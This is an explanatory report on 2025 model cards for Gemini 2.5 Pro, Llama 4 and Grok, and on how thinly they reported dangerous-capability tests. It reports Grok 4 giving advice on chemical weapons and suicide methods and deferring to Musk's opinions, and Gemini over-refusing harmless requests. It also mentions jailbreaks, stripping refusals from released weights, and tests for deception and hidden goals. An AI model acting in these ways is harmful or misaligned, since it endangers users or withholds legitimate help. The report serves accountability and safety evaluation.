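# Model cards criticized for sparse safety detail in 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 and Grok

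## What model cards are for and what companies had promised to publish

A model card is an AI developer's published description of a model's uses, limits, performance and safety testing. Some developers call a longer version a system card. For the most capable models, the card has become one of the main places where the public can learn whether the developer tested for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what the results were.

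In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta released Llama 4, and Elon Musk's company xAI released new versions of Grok. Critics complained that the model cards for these releases came late, did not appear, or contained almost nothing about severe harm. Sixty British parliamentarians were among those who objected. Whether the critics were right depends partly on what a model card is supposed to do and partly on what the companies had told governments they would publish.

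### From smile detectors to weapons tests

Model cards were originally meant to reveal when commercial systems worked badly for some groups of people, such as face-recognition software that failed on darker-skinned women. Buyers had no way to find this out in advance. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of what the model was for, what it was not for, and how well it performed for each group it might affect. Their two sample cards described a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector.

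The 2018 template has no section for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, a risk that a smile detector does not pose. It has a heading for ethical considerations but, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, no dedicated structure for safety evaluations or risk assessments. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta later formalized the system card, arguing that risk arises from the whole product, including its data and surrounding software, and not from the model alone. The distinction has since blurred. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) treat "model card" and "system card" as names for the same kind of report.

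OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published an early card with findings about severe dangers, the *GPT-4 System Card*, when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The company had recruited more than 50 outside experts, including specialists in chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk, to probe the model before release. A non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher interviewed in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023), could not recall another case of a developer devoting actual paragraphs to such dangers in a concrete system. Even so, OpenAI gave few specifics about the weapons tests. Sarah Shoker, who led that part of the work, said the company wanted to inform good-faith readers without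 informing bad actors, a trade-off developers have faced since.

Two months later, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that such tests should be routine. They were concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and wanted developers to report the results to outsiders as well as use them internally. Developers took up this reporting unevenly. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of 100 model cards, found technical categories of information in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

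### Refusing a request, and being able to help with it

Cards report safety tests of two quite different sorts, and a reader who confuses them will misread the results.

A refusal test measures whether a model turns down a harmful request. OpenAI tested GPT-4 this way with prompts meant to draw out hate speech or advice on self-harm or breaking the law, then used automatic classifiers and human reviewers to measure how often the model produced such content.

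A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether the model could help cause severe harm if it did not refuse. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Such questions matter even if they don't mention weapons, because a lack of practical laboratory skill may be one of the things that stops an amateur from making a pathogen, and a model that can troubleshoot like an expert might supply some of that skill. The extra help a model gives someone, compared with what they could do without it, is called uplift.

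A good result on a refusal test is weak evidence of what a model can do. Users regularly find "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's refusals. If the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, users can also retrain it to stop refusing. Refusals can also distort capability tests, since a model that declines to answer a virology test will score badly on it and look harmless. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list among the known faults of safety reporting that a developer can make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak by publishing results only for the version with safeguards. OpenAI dealt with this problem in 2023 by describing an early version of GPT-4 with minimal safeguards alongside the version it launched.

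### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that names the capabilities the company treats as dangerous and sets out what it will do when a model reaches them. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to an updated version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

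In most frameworks, the company describes how a model might contribute to a catastrophe, identifies the capability the model would need to do so, and sets that capability as a threshold. It then tests its models, usually before release and sometimes during training. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds protections against theft and misuse, or holds the model back until those protections are in place.

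The companies' thresholds differ. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are capabilities at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. One CCL concerns help to people with low to medium resources who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI has a "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat, and a "Critical" threshold above it. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of the company's catastrophe scenarios. xAI relies more than most companies on numerical scores.

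Most of these thresholds are described in words, but tests produce numbers, so someone has to decide which score counts as reaching the threshold. Google uses "alert thresholds", test results set below a CCL to warn that a model may reach it before the next round of testing. McCaslin and colleagues describe a "rule out" score. In their invented example, a developer decides beforehand that any score under 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skill. If the model scores 60% or more, the developer must test further, though the score proves little by itself. A company's statement that its model "did not reach" a threshold is therefore a judgement, which outsiders can check only if they have both the score and the cut-off.

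### The two promises

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. In the sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include the safety evaluations conducted, such as those of dangerous capabilities, "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

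Those last words and "within scope" both leave room for discretion. The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning more powerful than anything any company had yet released. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records that when eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. The new wording can therefore cover a model from a company that trails its rivals, if the model beats everything that company has made before. Neither wording contains a deadline for the report or a minimum level of detail, and nobody set up a mechanism to monitor compliance. The companies said they meant the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground, and Wang and colleagues note that the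 later repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI did not undo them.

The second promise dates from 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are mostly about safety frameworks. Each signatory was to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, setting thresholds for severe risk and explaining how it would keep its models below them.

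The signatories affirmed a list of existing good practices, one of which was to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also promised "public transparency on the implementation" of their risk assessments, thresholds and safeguards, except where openness would increase the danger or reveal business secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They were to share information they could not publish with trusted actors such as their home governments, as appropriate. They also agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing the risks of their models.

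The Seoul text goes further than the White House text on frameworks and outside involvement but is vaguer about test results. Only the White House text explicitly lists dangerous-capability evaluations among the things a public report should include. Neither mentions a "model card".

Google, Meta and OpenAI signed both sets of commitments. xAI signed only the second. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East agree safety commitments* lists it among 16 companies, but it was not among the 16 that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. In October 2023, Google also accepted a G7 code of conduct with similar language on public reporting (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

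### Six questions to ask of a card

Since the promises set no standard of detail, a reader needs one from elsewhere. McCaslin and colleagues drew up STREAM, a list of 28 reporting criteria for chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A shorter disclosure checklist will do for comparing whole cards:

1. Which dangers did the developer test for? A card may cover biological weapons thoroughly and leave out cyberattacks.
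2. How did it test? The format can change the result. On a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one right answer per question, OpenAI's o3 model and its older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio required every correct answer to each question, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%, so the easier format had hidden the newer model's progress.
3. What did the model score?
4. What was the baseline? A score means little until one knows how human experts, earlier models or people with an internet search do on the same task.
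5. What was the threshold, and did the developer fix it before seeing the result?
6. Who outside the company checked, and which version did they check? Developers keep changing models up to release and after it, so a test of an early version may not describe the one people use.

An invented developer, Alder, is about to release a model called Alder 2. Its model card has two sentences on severe harm: "We evaluated Alder 2 for CBRN risks. The model did not reach our critical threshold." The table compares these sentences with what Alder could have published about the same test.

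| Question | Alder's card | A better card for the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Which danger? | "CBRN risks" | Help for a novice attempting virology laboratory work; no tests of chemical, radiological or nuclear risks |
| How? | No answer | 200 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, several correct answers to each, ten runs, refusals switched off |
| What score? | No answer | 41% on average; individual runs between 38% and 44% |
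| What baseline? | No answer | Working virologists 52%; the previous model, Alder 1, 33% |
| What threshold? | "Did not reach", with no figure | 45%, fixed before the test; at or above it, Alder must run further tests |
| Who checked what? | No answer | A government institute repeated the test on the release version, also with refusals off, and got 42% |

Both cards are truthful, and both report that the model stayed below the threshold. The better card also shows that Alder 3 was four points below it after gaining eight points over its predecessor, so another gain of that size would take it past the threshold. Readers can question whether the 45% cut-off is too generous when working virologists score only 52%, and whether a written quiz is a good guide to what a novice could do in a lab. They can also see that the tests for "CBRN risks" covered only biology. The two-sentence version omits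 these details. It is a thin card, meaning one that gives no dangerous-capability test results a reader could judge, whether or not it mentions that tests took place.

A sparse model card is a reporting failure, but it doesn't prove that the testing was careless or the model is dangerous. Alder may have tested its model very well and kept the results private. McCaslin and colleagues likewise say that no one should use STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. They also accept that some details are too hazardous to publish. In those cases, they suggest that the developer show the material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

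A perfect STREAM score is also an unrealistic demand. Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025, one each from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and found seven criteria that none of the three met at all. For example, none printed a sample question from its biological or chemical tests. The six questions require much less than a perfect score would, and most take a sentence or two to answer.

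## What the public was told when the models were released

The complaints concerned four releases in 2025: xAI's Grok 3 in February, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, Meta's Llama 4 on 5 April, and xAI's Grok 4 on 9 July. Meta published a model card at launch, Google published one 22 days after launch, and xAI launched both versions of Grok without one. None of these first documents included a score from a dangerous-capability evaluation, though the companies differed in how much else they left out.

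### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a card after 22 days

Google's announcement covered the new model's performance but said nothing about safety testing. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, called the model the company's most intelligent. He reported that it had debuted at the top of LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by which answers people prefer, and had scored 18.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by subject experts.

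Google labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental" and first offered it to developers and Gemini Advanced subscribers. By the end of March, the company had opened the model to all Gemini users, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March*. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". Google still had not published the card a week later.

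Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) finally appeared on 16 April. It was about six pages long, and its largest item was a table of 12 performance benchmarks with scores for Gemini and five rival models. Google included results unfavourable to Gemini, such as its score of 63.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3%. Google also wrote careful notes before the table, explaining, for example, that where a Grok model has two scores on the same test, the higher one comes from a majority vote over 64 attempts.

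The card has one bullet point on severe harm, in a list of the kinds of evaluation Google carried out. It reads in full: "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations according to Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF)". Applying the six checklist questions to both kinds of test makes the difference in treatment clear.

| Question | Performance tests in the card | Dangerous-capability tests in the card |
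|---|---|---|
| What did Google test for? | Twelve named benchmarks, covering science, mathematics, coding and other skills | No answer, beyond a link to the framework |
| How? | One attempt per question unless stated, default settings, repeated trials on the smaller benchmarks | No answer |
| What score? | For example, 84.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions | No answer |
| What baseline? | Five models from other companies | No answer |
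| What threshold? | Does not apply | No answer |
| Who checked which version? | Google ran the tests itself, on a version it identifies by name and date | No answer |

A reader who followed the link could have learned that the framework covers four areas: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, machine-learning research (a model that speeds up the development of other models) and deceptive alignment (a model that might work against human control). Google intends to test its models in these areas in general, but the list doesn't show which tests it ran on this model or what the results were.

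Readers could not tell from Google's model card of 16 April whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a Critical Capability Level. Even the two-sentence Alder card was more informative, because it included a verdict.

Some of the gap between the two columns is reasonable, because publishing the details of a weapons test may do harm that publishing exam scores would not. But stating whether the model had reached a critical capability level (CCL) would hardly have helped an attacker, and Google did state this in an expanded model card published by 9 May.

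In the opening paragraph of the April card, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series reached "general availability", the company's term for a finished product rather than a preview that people can already use. It also promised separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations at regular intervals, "including one coming soon". Google gave no dates for any of these reports.

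Google also did not name any outside testers. The card describes "assurance evaluations" by people outside the team that developed the model. This separation is a useful safeguard, but those people could all be Google employees. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which approved the release, is part of Google DeepMind.

### Why a 3.6% improvement is hard to interpret

The safety numbers in the card come from automated refusal tests, and Google reported each result only as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of its content rules fell by 3.6% on text prompts in general, 2.1% across multiple languages and 4.2% on prompts with images. The tone of the model's refusals improved by 5.7%, and its ability to follow instructions while remaining safe improved by 12.6%.

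These changes are in percentage points, which are nearly impossible to interpret without a starting figure. If Gemini 1.5 Pro had broken the rules on 4% of the text prompts, a fall of 3.6 points would bring the rate to 0.4%, a 90% reduction. If it had broken them on 40% of the prompts, the same fall would leave the new model breaking them on 36.4%. The card is consistent with both cases. Elsewhere it mentions "low violation rates" in the assurance evaluations, which suggests the first case, but those were different tests and Google did not give the rates.

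Google had released Gemini 2.0 Pro between the baseline model and 2.5 Pro. Readers could therefore tell that 2.5 Pro broke the rules less often than a model two generations older, but not whether it did better or worse than its immediate predecessor.

Changes of this kind also depend heavily on the test. Google had updated its tests and automatic grading by the 9 May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). For the same March model, the reported improvement on text rose from 3.6 points to 7.0, while the improvement on images fell from 4.2 points to 0.8. Google rightly warned readers not to compare the new figures directly with those in earlier cards, but that leaves little use for the April figures.

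According to the April card, Gemini 2.5 Pro's main safety limitations were that it refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy" when it did so. These are real defects in a consumer product, and studying refusals will reveal them, but they have no bearing on whether the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The card never discusses those dangers, yet a reader who took "safety" in its broader sense could easily have come away reassured about them.

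### Llama 4: tests described, results withheld

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and let people download the weights. This makes capability testing more important, because a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it.

The card has a "Critical Risks" section that covers three areas. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which scores AI companies' disclosures item by item, reproduces the section in its *Meta Transparency Report*.

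Meta's model card for Llama 4 has a heading for CBRNE, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials. Meta wrote that it had applied "expert-designed and other targeted evaluations" to find out whether Llama 4 could meaningfully increase what malicious actors were able to do. This question, known as uplift, is the right one to ask, but the card gives no results, not even a statement that Meta found the risk acceptable. It also describes evaluations for chemical and biological weapons only, despite the broader heading.

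To address child safety, Meta said it filtered its training data and had a team of experts assess whether the model could produce harmful outputs. It used their findings to guide further training and expanded its tests to cover several languages and prompts with more than one image, but the card again gives no results.

The passage on cyberattacks is the fullest. Meta identified the capabilities a model would need to automate an attack, or to make human attackers faster or more skilled. It then built challenges to test for those capabilities and ran them on Llama 4 and on "peer models". It concluded that the Llama 4 models "do not introduce risk plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes". The card therefore gives a conclusion on one of its three critical risks, but it omits everything a reader would need to check it: how many challenges there were, how many Llama 4 solved, which peer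 models Meta used and how they did, and what result would have led Meta to the opposite conclusion.

The wording is also awkward, because the card's verdict is about "plausibly enabling" a catastrophe, while the test in Meta's safety framework is whether a model would "uniquely enable" one. Read literally, the verdict is the stronger statement, since a model could plausibly help with a catastrophe without being the only thing that made it possible. But the critical-risks section does not mention the framework, so readers had to guess whether Meta was reporting a decision under it.

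Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a lightly reworded copy of the card for customers of its Azure cloud service, covers the same three risks but leaves out the original's only verdict, the concluding sentence on cyberattacks.

Meta did better on the checklist than Google had with its April card. By the time people could download the models, Meta had named the dangers and outlined its methods. But it published no scores, baselines or thresholds, and named no outside tester. Stanford CRFM largely agreed. It gave Meta a point for naming the risks it had considered but none for evaluating them, because that point required precise figures. Meta also got no points on the items about outside evaluators.

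Meta gave precise figures in other parts of the card. It put the greenhouse gas emissions from training at 1,999 tons and reported that Maverick scored 69.8% on GPQA Diamond, against 49.0% for the largest of the earlier Llama 3.1 models. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult science questions and doesn't measure whether a model can help with a weapon, but a gain of more than 20 points is a reason to want the chemical and biological results.

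In the card's more routine safety tests, which covered common uses such as chatbots, Meta evaluated Llama together with Llama Guard 3, a separate program that filters prompts and responses. Meta recommends that developers use such filters, and many presumably do. But someone who downloads the model to misuse it will leave the filter off, and results for the two together would not show how the model behaves without it.

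Meta's launch announcement added little on severe harm. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the public material, Meta described an automated system that imitates moderately skilled attackers trying to break down the model's defences over several turns of conversation. Meta also reported that Llama 4 refused fewer requests than its predecessors and treated opposing political views more evenly. These statements concern how the model responds to requests rather than what it could do if it complied.

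The same announcement shows why the checklist includes a question about which version was tested. Meta advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for Maverick, but the score belonged to an "experimental chat" variant. Press reports soon pointed out that this variant was not identical to the model people could download. The mismatch came to light because LMArena is public. If a company ran its weapons tests on a different version from the one it released, outsiders would have no comparable way to notice.

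### Grok 3 and Grok 4: no card at launch

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for a Grok 3 model card in mid-2025 and found none. It also found no safety evaluations in xAI's announcement of the model. xAI had published performance results, and Google copied some of them into its own April model card, including a score of 80.2% on GPQA Diamond, a science exam. But the public could not tell whether xAI had tested Grok 3 for help with weapons.

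xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Eight days later, Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had still not published a model card or answered questions about whether one existed or would appear. The only information about dangerous capabilities came from Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI. In a post on X, he denied that the company had done no safety testing and wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals" on the model, but he gave no results.

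If Hendrycks was right, the public knew only that Grok 4 had been tested, which was about as much as Google had disclosed in its bullet point on Gemini 2.5 Pro. His social media post was a weaker source, because a company can be held to a statement in its own published model card more easily than to one made by an adviser.

xAI was more forthcoming about faults that users had already found. After the launch, people noticed that Grok 4 sometimes gave its surname as "MechaHitler" and that it looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. The company explained both. Asked for a surname, the model searched the internet and picked up a viral meme about an earlier version of Grok. Asked what it thought, it reasoned that it was xAI's product and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the model's instructions and posted the details on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

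This disclosure was useful and more specific than much of what appears in model cards, but disclosure after the fact cannot replace a card. Anyone can discover that a model gives an offensive surname by asking it, but finding out whether it gives a novice real help with a pathogen takes specialist tests, and the public is unlikely to learn the results if the developer doesn't publish them. xAI published a card for Grok 4 in August, some weeks after the model's release.

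### The documents side by side in July 2025

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared these documents with those of other developers. It counted the pages each company had devoted to what the institute called frontier risk, meaning roughly dangerous-capability evaluations, and recorded whether each had published figures from its biological and chemical tests.

| Model and developer | Length of document, in pages | Pages on frontier risk | Figures from biological tests? |
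|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 122 | 36 | Yes |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | 31.5 | 16 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), expanded card | 17 | 8 | Yes |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 14.5 | 1 | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | No card found | None | No |

The Gemini row describes the expanded card, which replaced the original card of 16 April sometime between that date and 9 May. The frontier risk entry for the original card would have been one bullet point.

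On the same day, 16 April, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini together with their system card, including the 16 pages on frontier risk. But Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, noted that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for another new model, GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Some developers outside the United States published less than Google or Meta. The Future of Life Institute found nothing about safety evaluations in the 22-page technical report that the Chinese company DeepSeek had issued on its R1 model.

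Page counts are only a rough guide to how much the public was told. Three of the documents cover more than one model. Anthropic's also describes Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's covers both o3 and o4-mini, and Meta's covers both Scout and Maverick. Meta's card is a web page, which ran to 14.5 pages when the Institute formatted it for printing. In April, Kahn and Nolan judged the same card to be similar in length to Google's, which had six pages.

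The counts also leave out material that companies published elsewhere, such as Google's 45-page paper on its tests for stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) and Anthropic's 25-page report on its safeguards. Dividing one column by the other doesn't give a useful comparison either. Google would score well above Anthropic, with 8 pages out of 17 against 36 out of 122, mainly because Anthropic wrote at length about other things, including 29 pages on whether Claude had hidden goals or deceived its users.

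A model card's content matters more than its length. The better of the two Alder cards answered all six questions about a virology test in a table that would fit on half a page. Meta devoted a whole page to its critical risks but included no test scores.

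## The case that the cards were too thin

Most of the experts who faulted Google's April card worked at non-profit policy organisations. Two safety researchers, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, criticised xAI over Grok 4, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, made the most specific complaint about Llama 4. Anyone can check some of these criticisms by reading the documents, but others concern what happened inside the companies, which the critics had to infer from what the companies did not disclose.

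### Rules that outsiders could not check

Gülen (2025) reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, believed Google had released so little information, so late, that nobody could verify its public commitments to safety and security.

Google's safety framework sets different requirements depending on which thresholds a model has reached. The April card omitted which thresholds, if any, Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached, so readers could not tell which of Google's promises applied.

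In the expanded card, Google disclosed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for a critical capability level called Cyber Uplift Level 1, though not the level itself. Google's framework called for a response, and the company said it was planning to test more often and speed up work on safeguards. Someone who had read only the April card would not have known to ask about that response, because nothing in the card suggested that one was needed.

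Wildeford's criticism is right about what the public was told, but governments may have known more. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK's AI institute for testing. Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked whether it had also submitted 2.5 Pro to the British or American institute.

The card dated 16 April named Google's Frontier Safety Framework in one bullet point and linked to it, but gave no results. In the press, Gülen attributed to Wildeford and Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, the incorrect claim that the card did not mention the framework. The error matters because a company that never mentions its framework may have ignored it, whereas Google stated in writing that it had carried out the evaluations. Critics could hold Google to that statement but couldn't test it without the results.

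### What Meta did not say about weapons

Stein-Perlman complained that Meta's card for Llama 4 contained no dangerous-capability results and did not even say what the results indicated about CBRN capabilities. He was right. In the relevant paragraph, Meta (2025) said only what its chemical and biological tests were for and that it had also tested for violations of its content policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rates the Llama 4 card's treatment of both weapons and cyberattacks as "minimal details", and Google's expanded card as "moderate" on weapons and "high" on cyberattacks.

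Meta stated a conclusion about cyberattacks, but Stein-Perlman gave a reason to doubt it. Language models had scored low on CyberSecEval 2, an earlier set of tests run by Meta, and the company had concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence in their present state. Other researchers then reran the tests but let the model reason step by step and use software tools, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. In the next version of the tests, Meta acknowledged the lack of step-by-step reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept the same method.

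This episode is probably the best argument for publishing results. Meta had drawn a reassuring conclusion from a weak test, and outsiders discovered the weakness because they could run the test themselves. Reed and colleagues likewise value detailed reporting because it lets third parties review a company's evaluations. With Llama 4, Meta again drew a reassuring conclusion about cyberattacks, but this time it published neither the challenges nor the scores. The earlier mistake does not show that the later conclusion was false, but it does show why outsiders needed more than Meta's assurance.

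Stein-Perlman also criticized companies that published far more than Meta. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he argued in June 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually failed to explain why their models' results, which often looked strong, meant that the models were safe. He added that the companies underestimated their models because they did not draw out everything the models could do. If he is right, a developer that added a table of scores to a thin card would also have to explain what score would have worried it, and why.

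### What a late card suggests

Kevin Bankston, a senior adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called Google's April card "meager". Kahn and Nolan reported that he thought the delay and the missing results suggested that Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model", and perhaps still hadn't. He thought it was also possible that Google had finished the tests but had a new policy of withholding the results until it released the model to all its users.

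Google's 2 April statement that testing came before release was narrower than it may have sounded. The spokesperson mentioned "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", which Google listed in the April card separately from its Frontier Safety Framework evaluations, which cover weapons and cyberattacks. But Google introduced the whole list, including the framework evaluations, by saying that a range of evaluations had taken place "prior to release". In the May version, Google dropped those three words and moved the framework evaluations into their own section. These changes may have been ordinary editing, so little can be concluded from them.

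In the May card, Google explained that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had already made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL). If one model stays below the alert thresholds, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach a CCL. It therefore tests at intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, rather than before every release. Under this approach, Google could have launched Gemini 2.5 Pro before finishing its dangerous-capability tests without breaking its own rules.

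The cyber result strengthens Bankston's suspicion. If Google already knew on 16 April that the model had reached an alert threshold, it published a card that left out the most important finding from its dangerous-capability tests. If it did not yet know, part of its testing or analysis was still unfinished three weeks after the public began using the model. The documents do not show which is true.

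A new policy explains the later events less well. Google published its results by 9 May, when it was still calling the model a preview, so any rule about waiting for the finished product did not last long. Another possibility is that Google had finished the tests but was slow to write them up.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. Her comparison assumes that Google did its safety checks late, which outsiders could not establish. But whether or not Google had finished its checks before release, people deciding whether to use Gemini 2.5 Pro, and businesses deciding whether to build on it, had no safety document to consult for 22 days. British lawmakers later raised the missing card in an open letter, described in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind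 of breach of trust* (2025).

### One report for a whole family of models

Google's spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that the company would publish its more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston feared that this would leave fine-tuned versions undocumented. Fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a particular job, can markedly change the model's behaviour. If Google adapted a model for cybersecurity, for example, the family report would contain the general model's scores on hacking challenges, but readers would most want to know about the adapted version, because its extra training might well raise those scores.

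This prediction was partly wrong. On 1 August 2025, Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), a separate document for one variant in the family.

Even a version with a card may have had few tests of its own. The May card covers two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one from March and one from 6 May. Google repeated only some of its cybersecurity tests on the newer version, which solved 13 of 28 medium-difficulty challenges, up from 11, and 5 of 8 easy ones, down from 6. Differences this small may be due to chance. Google ran no new tests for weapons, machine-learning research or deceptive alignment, and relied on the March results instead. That may have been sensible for two versions released six weeks apart, but it would be harder to defend for a version with specialised training.

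Woodside questioned whether the reports Google had promised would arrive on time. According to Gülen, he pointed out that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. By that account, Google then went ten months without another such report, during which it released Gemini 2.0 Pro. It had also published no report on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model announced the week before, though a spokesperson said one was "coming soon". Woodside hoped this meant Google would start reporting more often and would include models it had not yet released to the public.

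Given that record, Woodside had good reason to doubt a promise without a date. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, he had to wait about three weeks at most, as Google had published its results by 9 May. By August, Google could refer readers of the Deep Think card to a finished technical report on the 2.5 series.

### Grok 4 and publishing nothing

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of Grok 4 "completely irresponsible", as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified*. He objected that xAI had published no system card and no information about any safety or dangerous-capability evaluation. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless". Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own, but said that, unlike xAI, they "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and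 document findings".

Both researchers work for xAI's competitors. Barak acknowledged this, writing that it had made him reluctant to post and that his objection was "not about competition". The claim that xAI had published no card was true in July and anyone could check it, so their employers' interests matter little there. Those interests matter more in judging words like "reckless", since a rival gains when customers distrust Grok.

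Marks also claimed that xAI had done nothing to assess safety. That went beyond the evidence, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, denied it. Marks made a stronger point in a post quoted by Nolan, asking what tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results called for additional safeguards. Hendrycks did not answer any of these questions in his denial.

Barak wrote that Grok offered advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was unclear whether xAI had given it any safety training. He compared it unfavourably with DeepSeek's R1, which is easy to jailbreak but "at least sometimes requires" a jailbreak. An anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong tried the model and reported that it seemed to have "no meaningful safety guardrails". These observations are about refusals and do not show whether Grok 4's answers would have helped someone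 build a weapon.

Publishing nothing is worse than publishing late, although the two are the same to someone deciding whether to use a model in its first week. A Gemini user in early April had no more to read than a Grok user in July. But Google had promised a card, so reporters could track the delay and then examine the card when it arrived. xAI would not say whether it would publish one, so outsiders had no delay to track and no results to dispute.

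xAI eventually published its card too, but late. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the model's release, which is nearly twice as long as Google took.

### A race to the bottom

In an X thread that Kahn and Nolan quoted, Bankston wrote that Google's card pointed to "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". The idea is that each thin card makes the next one easier to excuse. Companies risk bad headlines if they publish worrying test results, while the criticism they risk by withholding them weakens as withholding becomes normal.

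Google's model card was one in a run of late, thin or missing documents, and it was not the first. Nolan and Kahn noted that, before the Gemini release, OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research product weeks after launching it.

The claim that one thin card led to another is an inference, and some of the evidence goes against it. OpenAI defended its decision not to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1 by comparing the model with OpenAI's other, stronger models, not by pointing to other companies' cards. In the same spring, OpenAI and Anthropic published long reports, with test results, on their most capable models. If there had been a general race to the bottom, those reports should have been sparse too.

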